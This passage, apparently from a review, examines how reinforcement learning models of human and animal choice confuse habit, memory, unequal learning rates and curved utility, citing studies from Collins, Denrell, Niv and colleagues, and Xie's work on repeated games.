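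Other familiar signs of the bias are also ambiguous. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, both optimists and repeaters settled on one of two equally good options, and both were slow to adapt to a reversal. They propose a task with four options instead:

| Option | Average payment | Typical spread | In the learning phase, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Mostly choose it |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Mostly choose it |
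| 3 | 1 | 1 | Mostly pass it over |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | Mostly pass it over |

People first choose between options 1 and 4 and between options 2 and 3, and see both outcomes each time. They then choose between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, without feedback. Someone with a confirmation bias gives extra weight to high payments from the options they usually choose, so option 1, with its larger surprises, comes to seem better than option 2. They also give extra weight to low payments from the options they pass over, so option 3 comes to seem worse than option 4. A repeater has no reason to prefer either option in the new pairs, because they have chosen both about equally often. A person who likes risk would prefer options 1 and 3. So far the evidence that this method works comes from simulations.

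### Working memory and habit

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) gives repetition a larger role. The models above add habit to gradual value learning. Collins argues that much of what looks like gradual value learning is a mixture of habit and working memory, the small store of things a person can actively keep in mind.

In six of the seven datasets, which have 594 people in all, participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate. Each block had two to six pictures. People can easily remember the answers for two pictures, but most can't hold six in mind, so they have to rely more on a slower process.

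Collins looked at which mistakes people made. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture of a cat, and a person has already tried key 1 twice and key 3 once. If bad outcomes lower a key's value, the next mistake is more likely to be key 3. With few pictures, people did avoid the mistake they had made more often. In four of the five datasets that went up to six pictures, they showed no sign of doing so at six. In two datasets, mistakes late in a block were more often ones the person had already made repeatedly.

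A model combining working memory with gradual value learning could not reproduce this pattern, even when bad outcomes had no effect on the value learning, because people would still have used working memory to avoid old mistakes. In the best-fitting model, the slow process strengthened the link between picture and key after every press, right or wrong. This process cannot learn the correct answer alone, but if working memory leads the person to the right key often enough, pressing it becomes a habit.

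Collins simulated a task with two buttons and found that the habit process, guided by working memory, came to favour the better button more strongly the more often that button was rewarded, just as ordinary value learning would. The fast learning of working memory can also be mistaken for a high α. An estimated learning rate may therefore mix how well a person remembers the last few outcomes with how quickly they form habits, neither of which is the gradual averaging that α is supposed to describe.

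Even when feedback was misleading 8% or 23% of the time, as in the seventh dataset, a mixture of working memory and habit fitted the 34 participants best. This partly answers the objection that averaging truthful feedback is pointless because one correct answer is enough to identify the right response. Collins grants that a different form of value learning might explain the mistakes. A model with all three processes also reproduced them, though it fitted worse overall, so gradual value learning may matter more in other tasks. The case is strongest for learning which response goes with which picture, and weaker for tasks where people must track slowly changing payments.

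### Letting the data choose the learning rule

Researchers wrote down the learning rules in all these disputes in advance, but some newer methods search for the rule. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) applies AI-discovered programs to people choosing among four options that pay 1 to 100 points. The program first seemed to nudge the chosen option's value towards each new reward, as the standard rule does, but automatic simplification showed that it could just as well replace the old value with the latest reward, as working memory would. The values of the other options drifted towards an average of recent rewards.

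This rule makes the unusual prediction that a high reward on the last trial encourages a person to repeat the choice, but earlier high rewards encourage switching, because they are retained only in the values of the alternatives. The result supports Collins's claim that memory is important, but not the claim that gradual learning is absent, since the program still averages rewards over time.

*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) uses a neural network to learn the whole update rule from mouse data. Each mouse saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report the side. Under a softmax rule, the log-odds of reporting "right" were w₁s + w₀, where s is the strength of the pattern, positive on the right and negative on the left. The weight w₁ measures how strongly the pattern guides the choice, and w₀ is a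 bias towards one side. After each trial, the network takes in the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the reward, and outputs a change in the weights. A second version also has a memory of earlier trials.

In simulations, the networks recovered known learning rules. After training on data from some mice, they predicted other mice's choices better than a standard machine-learning rule did, and the version with memory did best. That version made larger updates after a run of rewarded trials. In both versions, errors also changed the weights in a direction that made the mice less accurate. Habit would have this effect, because a mouse that has just turned the wheel the wrong way for a pattern becomes more likely to do so again. The resemblance to Collins's human data is suggestive, but the mice were learning a task from scratch over thousands of trials.

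The network can fit any learning rule, but the decision rule is fixed. The decision rule has no separate parameter for choice sensitivity, so w₁ combines what the mouse has learned with how consistently it acts on that learning. If a mouse already knew the task and merely became more attentive, w₁ would rise and the network would fit the rise as learning. The main model has no separate term for repetition either, so a tendency to turn the wheel the same way as last time would appear as an update to w₀. Liu and colleagues tried adding the previous trial to the decision rule, and the network with memory still predicted better. This shows that earlier events matter, but it doesn't show whether they affect what the mouse learns or only how it chooses.

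## Risk avoidance learned from experience

Suppose one button always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 or nothing with equal chances. Someone who isn't told the odds may try both for a while and end up avoiding the variable button. If the person knew the odds, an economist would explain this by curved utility, meaning that the second half-unit of payment adds less utility than the first. When people learn the odds from experience, there are two other explanations. They may learn more from bad surprises than from good ones, the opposite of the positivity bias in the previous section, and so undervalue variable options. Or they may have had bad luck with the variable button and stopped pressing it before more tries could correct their low estimate of it.

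### Curved utility and unequal learning

Take a person with linear utility who learns at a rate of α⁺ = 0.1 after good surprises and α⁻ = 0.2 after bad ones. If this person keeps pressing a button that pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, its value Q settles, on average, where rises and falls balance:

p × α⁺ × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × α⁻ × Q

Solving for Q gives

Q = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

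With an even chance of winning, Q is 1/3. A steady payment causes no lasting surprises, so the person learns its value correctly and treats the gamble like a sure payment of 1/3.

A second person learns equally from good and bad surprises but has the utility function u(x) = x^0.63. For this person, the value of the even gamble settles at 0.5 units of utility, which is also the utility of a sure 1/3. The two people therefore value this gamble the same, but they value other gambles differently.

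| Chance of winning 1 | Worth to the unequal learner | Worth to the person with curved utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.85 |

An experimenter can therefore separate the two explanations by varying the chance of winning. Suppose both people have β = 10 and choose between the 25% gamble and a sure 0.125. If their values have settled, the unequal learner takes the gamble about 54% of the time and the other person about 45%. The gap reaches two standard errors after roughly 115 such choices.

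An experiment with only the even gamble gives the observer much less evidence for telling the two people apart. Once the unequal learner's value has settled at 1/3, a win raises it by 0.1 × 2/3 and a loss lowers it by 0.2 × 1/3, which is 0.067 in both cases. If the person with curved utility has a learning rate of 0.133, each outcome also moves their value by 0.067, or 0.133 × 1/2. The two differ only slightly on the next press. If a loss follows the win, it lowers the value by 0.080 for the unequal learner and 0.076 for the person with curved utility.

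Choices between steady payments reveal curvature more directly. With the utility function x^0.63, going from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.65 to utility, but going from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.35. The person with curved utility should therefore make more mistakes choosing between 0.5 and 1 than between 0 and 0.5, while the unequal learner should find both choices equally easy.

### Bad luck that goes uncorrected

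*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called the third explanation the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, hot or cold.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a person has linear utility, β = 4 and a learning rate of 1 for all surprises, so the variable button's value is its latest outcome. After a win, the person presses it 88% of the time, and a new outcome soon replaces the win. After a loss, they press it 12% of the time, so the value stays at the loss for about eight trials. Since wins and losses are equally common, the person presses the variable button once every 4.8 trials on average, or 21% of the time, even though both buttons pay the same on average.

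The same reasoning gives the long-run share for slower learners and for more consistent choosers.

| Learning rate α | Presses the variable button, β = 4 | Presses the variable button, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 6% |
| 1 | 21% | 1% |

Simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) show the same dependence on α and β. Denrell and March had already concluded that slower or less precise adaptation makes people take more risks.

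An observer can easily mistake this for a preference for safety. An observer who knew that β was 4 but ignored learning would infer from the 36% in the table that the gamble is worth 0.35 to the person, nearly the same as for the two people above. An observer who records every outcome and fits the learning model trial by trial avoids this error, because the model accounts for the person's bad luck.

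The experimenter can also remove the effect by showing what the variable button would have paid on trials when the person didn't press it. A loss then influences choices for no longer than a win does, and every share in the table becomes 50%. Curved utility would still make people avoid the button. Unequal learning would too, if people learn from forgone outcomes in the same way as from those they receive. Palminteri and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on that assumption, because people who saw both outcomes learned more from losses than from wins only for the symbol they had not chosen.

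*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) shows that even a risk-neutral person who follows an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same average. Testing an option that looks bad costs money, so it can be sensible to stop before finding out whether it really is bad. The theory also implies that people take more risks when they are told what the options they didn't choose would have paid, in line with experiments.

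If the gamble has a small chance of a very bad outcome, adaptive sampling can instead produce risk seeking. Suppose an option pays slightly more than the sure thing nine times in ten and much less one time in ten. Among people who have tried it five times, 59% have never seen the bad outcome, so they overestimate the option's value.

The bias can appear even when people don't avoid an option entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers learners who only try it less often after poor payments. The payments follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner sees two payments, then ten more if the first two average above zero, or one more if they don't. The learner then estimates the option's value as the average of all the payments seen. Across learners, these estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below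 zero.

Later payments dilute a good start more than a bad one because more of them follow a good start. If the first two payments average 1, ten more follow and the expected overall average falls to 1/6. If the first two average −1, just one more follows and the expected overall average rises only to −2/3.

A Bayesian learner takes the amount of evidence into account, and Denrell proves that this removes the bias on average across learners. But if the payments and the prior are both normally distributed, and learners with higher early beliefs take larger samples, more than half of learners still end up with an estimate below the prior mean. The rest have estimates far enough above the prior mean to bring the average back up to it.

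Evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Denrell's overview page, *Hot Stove Effect*, cites experiments in which people took fewer risks as they gained experience. This fits the effect, because the chance of having had a bad run grows over time. The page also cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, in which executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. But stronger learning from bad surprises would have the same result.

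By contrast, *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert) found that the typical participant did not become risk averse. The chances of a good outcome kept changing in its tasks, which gives people a reason to return to an option that has recently paid badly. Participants also showed inertia, meaning they tended to stay with the risky option even after a loss. Inertia would weaken the sampling effect, because people who stay with the risky option keep seeing the outcomes that correct a bad impression of it.

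### Five slot machines in a brain scanner

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, used people's choices and brain signals to try to distinguish the three explanations. Sixteen people learned what five coloured slot machines paid. One always paid 40 cents, one always paid 20 cents and two paid nothing. The fifth paid 40 cents or nothing with equal probability.

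After a practice session, each person did 234 trials in the scanner. Thirty were choices between the sure 20 cents and the gamble, and 80 were choices in which one machine was plainly better. On another 104, only one machine appeared and the person had to play it. These forced trials limited the sampling effect, because even people who avoided the gamble kept seeing what it paid. Niv and colleagues also arranged the gamble's payments so that every eight plays included exactly four wins.

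By the last session, when one machine was better, people chose it 95% of the time. Most preferred the sure 20 cents to the gamble, a few preferred the gamble, and some changed their preference between sessions.

Niv and colleagues fitted three models, all with the softmax rule. The first had linear utility and one learning rate. The curved-utility model added a parameter for how much more people valued 40 cents than 20, and the unequal-learning model instead had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The extra parameter was worth including for 14 of the 16 people in the unequal-learning model, but for only 6 in the curved-utility model. In a direct comparison of these two models, unequal learning fitted better for 15 of the 16.

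Across people, avoiding the gamble correlated strongly with the parameters of both models, at 0.90 for the gap between the learning rates and −0.91 for the utility of 40 cents. These correlations are too similar to distinguish the models, so the better fit must come from finer details of the choices. The calculation above suggests that reactions to an even gamble would contribute little to the better fit, so the choices between sure payments may have contributed a good deal.

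Niv and colleagues also used brain data to compare the models. They recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region that receives dopamine signals, and confirmed that this activity tracked the gap between outcome and expectation. When a machine appears, the person learns what is on offer, so the signal at that moment reflects the machine's learned value. They used only forced trials so that they could measure this value without the influence of a choice.

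People whose signal was stronger for the sure 20 cents than for the gamble also chose the 20 cents more often, with a correlation of 0.60. This counts against the even-handed model, which predicted no difference between the two signals on forced trials. It also suggests that risk avoidance does not come only from the decision rule, since people had no choice to make on these trials. But Niv and colleagues grant that the brain might learn average payment and risk separately and combine them in this region.

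To test for curved utility, Niv and colleagues compared the signals for the machines that always paid 0, 20 or 40 cents. If risk-averse people valued the second 20 cents less than the first, the signals should have reflected this. They found no significant relationship. They call this null result inconclusive, though the same test had enough power to detect the difference between the gamble and the sure 20 cents. They also note that utility should be nearly linear over such small sums.

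The brain data don't directly show unequal learning either. Niv and colleagues looked for a matching asymmetry in the response to good and bad outcomes but found none. They suggest the asymmetry could instead arise at a later step, if rises and falls in dopamine change the connections between neurons by different amounts.

### Later tests

The asymmetry in these data remained when Sugawara and Katahira allowed for a tendency to repeat past choices. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences and a preliminary test* (2021) fits a model with both unequal learning and curved utility to data from 51 people. Even with curved utility in the model, people who learned relatively more from good surprises took more risks, with correlations of 0.48 for gains and 0.52 for losses.

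A fixed pair of learning rates may be too simple. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, predicted that good surprises make people seek risk and bad ones make them avoid it, and their participants behaved this way. Part of a person's attitude to risk may therefore change from moment to moment.

The most direct challenge to Niv and colleagues' conclusion uses their own data. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose that any surprise, good or bad, makes an outcome worth less to the person. A reward r then has the utility

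r − d × |r − Q|

where d measures how much surprise spoils the outcome. Their model fitted Niv and colleagues' data better than unequal learning did. It also did better on the choices of 163 people among four options with the same average payment but different spreads.

This looks like a victory for utility over learning, but the two models are almost the same. When r is above Q, the new model changes Q by α(1 − d)(r − Q). When r is below Q, it changes Q by α(1 + d)(r − Q). That is unequal learning with

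α⁺ = α(1 − d)

α⁻ = α(1 + d)

The unequal learner from the start of this section, with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, can also be described as having a learning rate of 0.15 and d = 1/3. The two descriptions give every sequence of choices the same probability, whatever the odds or payments. The better fit must therefore come from how Sumiya and Katahira set up the models. For example, all the models included extra learning on early trials, and in the surprise model d made this extra learning unequal too. The surprise model also allowed α⁻ to exceed 1, and the priors differed.

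Varying the chance of winning can distinguish unequal learning from ordinary curved utility, but not from a dislike of surprise. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* cites Niv and colleagues' experiment as evidence that sensitivity to risk is "integral to the learning process itself". But the choices in that experiment fit equally well with people who learn evenly and enjoy a win less when it is surprising. The difference matters to anyone advising these people, because an unequal learner underrates the gamble, while someone who dislikes surprise is right to avoid it.

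Evidence other than people's choices could help. Sumiya and Katahira cite a study in which people tensed their frowning muscles just after receiving surprising information, and another in which monkeys hesitated to take food that was better than they expected. Both studies suggest that surprise can be unpleasant in itself, but neither shows that this explains how people choose between gambles.

The same ambiguity affects explanations of how illness changes people's choices. *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* (2016) tests the idea that people with this inherited movement disorder take more risks because good surprises affect their learning more than bad ones. Its model multiplies a single learning rate by 1 + κ after good surprises and 1 − κ after bad ones. This is Sumiya and Katahira's model with κ in place of −d, so a patient who simply enjoyed being surprised would make the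 same choices.

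## Repeated games: estimating learning when money is taken for utility

In a game, unlike on a slot machine, a player's earnings depend partly on what someone else does, and that person may be learning too. Economists have people play the same game dozens or hundreds of times to see whether their choices settle into a stable pattern and, if so, which one and how quickly. To explain the results, they fit learning models to the choices, usually assuming that a player's utility in each round is the money earned.

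### Reinforcement learning and belief learning

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first earns 4 points if the sides match, and the second earns 4 points if they differ.

Economists have mainly used two kinds of learning model for such games. In reinforcement learning, an action becomes more attractive when it pays off, and what the player would have earned from the other action has no effect. In belief learning, the player predicts the opponent's next move from past moves and favours the action with the higher expected payoff.

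Suppose the second player has shown heads in three rounds out of four. A first player who counts all rounds equally will expect heads with 75% probability, so showing heads is worth 3 points on average and showing tails 1. But a player with no beliefs about the opponent could get the same numbers by averaging what each side would have earned: 4, 4, 4 and 0 for heads, and 0, 0, 0 and 4 for tails. An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether the player predicts the opponent or keeps a tally of payoffs, but might be able to tell by asking players what they expect. Belief learning differs from reinforcement learning in that the tally includes payoffs the player would have earned by showing the other side.

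Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, combined the two in one model. Each action has an attraction Q, which has the same role as a button's value in the two-button task. After each round, the attractions change as follows:

Q ← MQ + u(payoff), for the action the player chose

Q ← MQ + δ × u(payoff it would have earned), for any other action

M is the share of the old attraction that carries over to the next round, and δ is the weight on forgone payoffs. The softmax rule turns attractions into choices. The model is reinforcement learning when δ = 0, and belief learning when δ = 1 if it also divides each attraction by a count of past rounds to make it an average instead of a total.

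Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, and those of M were about 0.8 to 1. The mixed model generally fitted better than either pure form, although belief learning did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Recovering a known rule

An estimate of δ = 0.5 could mean that people give forgone payoffs half the weight of real ones, or that the data contain little information about δ. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four estimation methods on simulated experiments, where the true learning rule was known. With all four, it was difficult to tell which rule had generated the data. Salmon (2004), in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, describes the problem as a lack of power to reject incorrect models, so a good result for one rule is weak evidence against the others.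 Salmon also finds signs that people change their decision rule as they play, which would make any model with fixed parameters wrong.

Matching pennies shows one reason for the difficulty. If a player wins with heads, heads gains 4 and tails gains nothing, whatever δ is. If the player loses with heads, heads gains nothing and tails gains 4δ. From even odds, a win therefore raises the log-odds of showing the same side again by 4β, and a loss lowers them by 4βδ. When β is 0.05, a player repeats a losing side 45% of the time if δ is 1 and 47.5% of the time if δ is 0.5. This gap would reach two standard errors after about 1,600 such choices.

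Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, found that the likelihood for this game has a ridge along which βδ is constant. At β = 0, δ has no effect on choices. In equilibrium each player shows heads half the time, which is also what β = 0 predicts, so the closer people come to equilibrium play, the less their choices reveal about how they learned it.

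James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, simulated people who learn to bid. In one task, the bidder bids on an item and buys it at a randomly drawn price if that price is below the bid. After 50 rounds, a statistical test could not distinguish the bid probabilities of reinforcement learners with perfect memory from those of belief learners, for most settings of the model's remaining parameter. But bidders with identical parameters usually ended up with clearly different bid probabilities if they had faced different prices. James and Reagle compared only the final probabilities, and the full sequence of bids may contain more information.

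Longer experiments would help, but they might need hundreds of rounds. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, simulated 14 players of a coordination game and estimated each player's parameters separately. Real experiments typically last 30 to 50 rounds. With 30 rounds, the search for the best estimate failed in one third to two thirds of attempts. One player's true parameters were M = 0.5 and β = 0.5, but the estimates averaged 0.33 and 0.89. The estimates became reasonably precise only at around 500 rounds.

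Cabrales and García-Fontes explain why estimates of β tend to be too high. In a short record, a player may by luck have chosen only the better action, and the best fit to that record is infinite sensitivity. Because β cannot be negative, no unlucky record can lower the average estimate by as much.

Experimenters can instead recruit more players. Ichimura and Bracht compared five pairs playing 40 rounds with one pair playing 200. Data from the five pairs gave much better estimates of players' starting attractions, whose influence fades after the early rounds, and usually better estimates of M. Ichimura and Bracht recommend experiments with more people and fewer rounds.

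But combining data from many people creates a different problem if the people differ. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that estimating one set of parameters for everyone can strongly favour reinforcement learning over belief learning.

This can happen even when nobody learns. Suppose half the players choose X 73% of the time and the other half choose Y 73% of the time. Across all players, those who chose X in the last round choose it again 61% of the time, while those who chose Y switch to X 39% of the time. If payoffs are positive, reinforcement learning can explain this pattern because each choice makes the chosen action more attractive, but belief learning can't because it depends only on the opponent's moves. Wilcox found that letting the parameters vary between people greatly reduced the bias, even when the model assumed the wrong kind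 of variation.

### A constant that changes choices

All these models require a number for the utility of each payoff. In *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, Xie (2019) argues that using the amount of money as that number can be a mistake even when players are risk-neutral.

In Xie's main example, each player chooses between a safe action X, which always pays $4, and a risky action Y, which pays $9 if the other player also chooses Y and $1 otherwise. Suppose the utility of money is its square root, so $4, $9 and $1 are worth 2, 3 and 1. Both players choose X in the first round. X's attraction then rises by 2 and Y's by δ × 1. If every payoff were worth 2 units more, X's attraction would rise by 4 and Y's by δ × 3. The table shows how often the player chooses X again, with β = 1 and both attractions starting at zero.

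| Weight on forgone payoffs δ | Utility is √money | Utility is √money + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 92% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |

In standard choice theory, these two utility functions describe the same person, who would make the same choice between any two gambles. But if δ is below 1, the chosen action gets the whole of the added constant and the other action gets only part of it. Adding c to every utility raises the log-odds of repeating the last choice by

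β(1 − δ)c

Xie proves that adding a constant to utility leaves all choices unchanged only if δ is 1 and the attractions of chosen and unchosen actions fade at the same rate. Otherwise, u(0) = 0 is an assumption about the player. In a reinforcement model, it means an action that pays nothing counts as neither a success nor a failure. But someone who came to the laboratory expecting to earn money might well see a round that pays nothing, or even $1, as a failure.

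If both attractions fade at the same rate, adding the constant c to utility changes the choice probabilities exactly as the fading record of past choices did in the repetition models. If δ is below 1, a positive c acts like a tendency to repeat choices, and a negative c like a tendency to avoid repeating them. An observer can therefore estimate u(0) from choices only by assuming that players have no such tendency. Xie's model has no separate term for repetition.

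### Estimating utility and learning together

Xie estimates the utility function and the learning rule from the same choices, using a more flexible version of Camerer and Ho's model. Each round, the chosen action keeps a share M_c of its attraction, and an unchosen action keeps a share M_u. A forgone payoff gets weight δ_L if it was lower than the payoff the player received, and δ_H if it was equal or higher. A player who regrets missed opportunities might have a high δ_H.

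As in the two-button task, choices do not identify β separately from the scale of utility, so Xie sets β = 1. If people have the same utility function across several games, Xie needs to fix β in only one game and can estimate it in the others.

The remaining components can be identified if players have the same parameters and an increasing utility function, follow the softmax rule and play at least three rounds. Suppose some players choose X twice, and their opponents make the same move both times. Let u_X be the utility of what X earned and u_Y the utility of what Y would have earned. With both attractions starting at zero, the log-odds of choosing X are

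after one round: u_X − δu_Y

after two rounds: (1 + M_c)u_X − (1 + M_u)δu_Y

The choice probabilities also identify M_c and M_u, so if these differ, the two equations give u_X and δu_Y. Players who chose Y twice against the same moves reveal u_Y in the same way. Dividing δu_Y by u_Y then gives δ.

Data from only two rounds would separate the components weakly. With M_c = 0.9 and M_u = 0.7, a player with u_X = 2 and δu_Y = 0.5 chooses X 82% of the time after one round and 95.0% after two. A player with u_X = 2.5 and δu_Y = 1 chooses X 82% and 95.5% of the time. Telling these players apart after the second round would take more than 9,000 choices, so estimation requires longer and more varied sequences.

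If M_c and M_u are equal, as in Camerer and Ho's model, the second equation is a multiple of the first and adds no information, so the experimenter needs more varied payoffs. Each pair of payoffs gives two equations, one for players who received the first payoff and one for players who received the second. If a payoff appears in more than one pair, its utility must satisfy the equations for all of them. Xie's condition uses four suitably overlapping pairs, which give eight equations for six utilities and two weights. If δ_L and δ_H are also both 1, the choices identify only differences in utility, because adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the choices.

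One exception affects the tasks in earlier sections. In the two-button task, u(0) is not identified if the starting values are unknown. The pressed button's value moves towards the reward and the other button's value stays the same, so adding 1 to the utility of every reward and to both starting values makes every later value 1 higher and changes no choice. Economists call this learning rule payoff assessment. Xie lists it among the rules that meet the conditions, but it meets them only if something else fixes the starting values. The same problem arises in Xie's model whenever δ_L and δ_H both equal (1 − M_u)/(1 − M_c). The estimates below are far from this case.

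### What goes wrong when money stands in for utility

Xie simulated 500 pairs playing the game with the safe and risky actions for 50 rounds, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The true utility function was the square root of money. The table shows the average estimates under three treatments of utility.

| Parameter | True value | Money as utility | √money + 2 as utility | Utility estimated |
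|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ_L, weight on lower forgone payoffs | 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| δ_H, weight on higher forgone payoffs | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| M_u, memory for unchosen actions | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| M_c, memory for chosen actions | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

When money is taken for utility, the estimated memory parameters are nearly right, but the estimated weights on forgone payoffs are in the wrong order. A psychologist might conclude that people dwell on alternatives that would have paid less and neglect those that would have paid more. The estimate of 1.76 varied by only about 0.03 between samples, so the psychologist could not tell from its precision that anything was wrong.

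In the fourth column, the assumed attitude to risk is right and only the constant is wrong. Because the assumed utilities are too high, the model predicts too much repetition, and the estimated weights on forgone payoffs rise to offset this. In a simpler simulation with one memory parameter and a single δ, set to 0.5, the wrong constant raised the estimate of δ to 0.72, while using money as utility lowered it to 0.39.

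Predicting play requires knowing the utility function as well as the learning parameters. Xie also simulated 100,000 pairs with the true parameters and different utility functions. With money as utility, both players in half the pairs were choosing Y, the better outcome for both, by about the tenth round. With the true utility function, players learned more slowly and fewer than half the pairs reached this outcome. Adding the constant lowered the share further.

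When Xie estimated utility along with the learning parameters, the average estimates were all close to the true values, but the estimates were less precise. The standard deviation of the estimates of δ_L was 0.14, compared with 0.05 when the utility function was known. The estimated utility of $9 had a standard deviation of 0.43 around a true value of 3. Xie attributes Salmon's less encouraging results partly to sample size, since Salmon simulated experiments with 40 subjects instead of 1,000. But Xie's simulated players were all identical, and Xie fitted the same model that had generated their choices, so these results are close to the best case.

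### Twelve games in Bonn

Xie then applied the method to data that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura first published in 2008. At the University of Bonn, 864 students each played one of 12 games for 200 rounds, always in the same role but against changing opponents. In one game, the first player chooses between X and Y. X pays 10 points if the opponent chooses X and nothing otherwise, while Y pays 9 if the opponent chooses X and 10 otherwise. As in matching pennies, whatever the two players choose in every game, one of them would have done better with the other action.

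The students knew all the payoffs and saw the opponent's choice after each round, so they could work out what their other choices would have earned. A hundred points were worth €1.60, and students earned about €24 on average.

Some students ignored earlier rounds. To find the learners, Xie tested whether each student's choices responded to the opponent's previous move, and kept the 463 whose response was significant at the 1% level.

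The model in the middle column of the table estimates utility but assumes equal memory for chosen and unchosen actions. The log-likelihood measures fit, and values closer to zero are better.

| | Money as utility | Utility estimated, equal memory | Utility estimated, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ_L | 1.78 | 0.73 | 2.60 |
| δ_H | 2.20 | 0.77 | 3.17 |
| M_u | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| M_c | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
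| Log-likelihood | −47,012 | −47,117 | −46,141 |

When money is taken for utility, the estimates of both weights on forgone payoffs (the δs) are more than 30% lower than in the full model, while the memory parameters barely change. This is consistent with the simulation, in which utility mainly affects the δs. A statistical test firmly rejects money as utility, but the full model predicts individual choices only modestly better. The geometric mean of the probability it gives to the action the student actually chose is about 60.8%, compared with 60.2% when money is the utility.

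Xie suggests that people judge the action they have been using by its long record and the alternative mostly by what it would have paid last time, so weights of 2.60 and 3.17 on missed payoffs need not mean that people care more about what they missed than about what they got. After five rounds, an action that a student keeps choosing retains 65% of its old attraction, while one the student doesn't choose retains about 0.1%. Over a long run of the same choice, the effects of a constant payoff add up to 12 times its utility for the chosen action, but only about 3.4 to 4.2 times for the other.

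The middle column supports this reading: when the model requires memory to be equal, the weights on forgone payoffs fall below 1, as in earlier research. Whether forgone payoffs seem to count for more or less than real ones therefore depends on what the model assumes about memory, and the model fits better when memory can be unequal.

Xie also fitted a model labelled payoff assessment, which did much worse (log-likelihood −52,405). But the parameter values listed for it make an unchosen action's attraction drop to zero each round, whereas payoff assessment should leave it unchanged. The poor fit therefore isn't evidence against payoff assessment in the two-button task.

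An earlier analysis of these games shows that a difference in utility can easily look like a difference in learning. In 2012, Chmura, Goerg and Selten proposed a rule called impulse matching, in which the player shifts towards whichever action would have earned more, and losses count double. A loss means earning less than the player could have guaranteed. In the game above, the first player can guarantee 9 points by choosing Y. Xie shows that with softmax choices, this rule is equivalent to combining perfect memory and δ_L = δ_H = 1 with a utility function that is half as steep above the guaranteed amount as below it.

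### Risk aversion over pennies

The estimated utility function flattens as payoffs rise. The first point adds about 0.10 units of utility and the tenth only about 0.02. Xie interprets this as risk aversion, but ten points were worth only 16 cents. Students may instead have reacted less than proportionally to larger numbers, which is how Khaw and colleagues explain risk aversion over small stakes.

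Xie's estimate of u(0) is −0.074, with a standard error of 0.012, which suggests that students treated a payoff of zero as a failure. The break-even payoff is about 0.7 points, or roughly one cent. But the constant's effect builds up, and after a long run of the same choice it has lowered the attraction of the chosen action by about 0.9 and that of the other by about 0.3, so the log-odds of continuing are about 0.6 lower. Alternatively, students may have broken off long runs on purpose, because a predictable player loses in games like matching pennies. In a model without a separate term for repetition, this strategy could appear as a dislike of earning nothing.

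Xie approximated the utility curve with a cubic polynomial to avoid estimating a separate utility for each of the 19 different payoffs in the 12 games. Xie describes the resulting curve as concave, meaning that each extra point adds less utility than the one before. But the published coefficients imply that the curve starts to steepen between 10 and 17 points, and payoffs went up to 22, so the evidence for flattening applies to the lower payoffs.

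To check whether the extra parameters only fitted noise, Xie estimated the models on the games with a constant total payoff and used them to predict choices in the others, then did the reverse. Both times, the full model predicted substantially better than the simpler ones, by about as much as it had improved the original fit. This is good evidence that the added flexibility captures something real. But the parameters may not all mean what their names suggest, because a habit or a strategy of being unpredictable would also carry over from one set of games to the other.

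### Who was in the sample, and how they chose

The estimates treat all 463 students as identical, a practice Wilcox criticised. Some students probably favoured one action throughout, and a model with one set of parameters can only account for this through their past choices. A long memory for chosen actions would fit this pattern, so part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.25 may reflect differences between students. Xie points out that a model with several types of people would be identified, but considered it too hard to compute. The statistical tests may also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 200 choices made by one unusual student are not independent.

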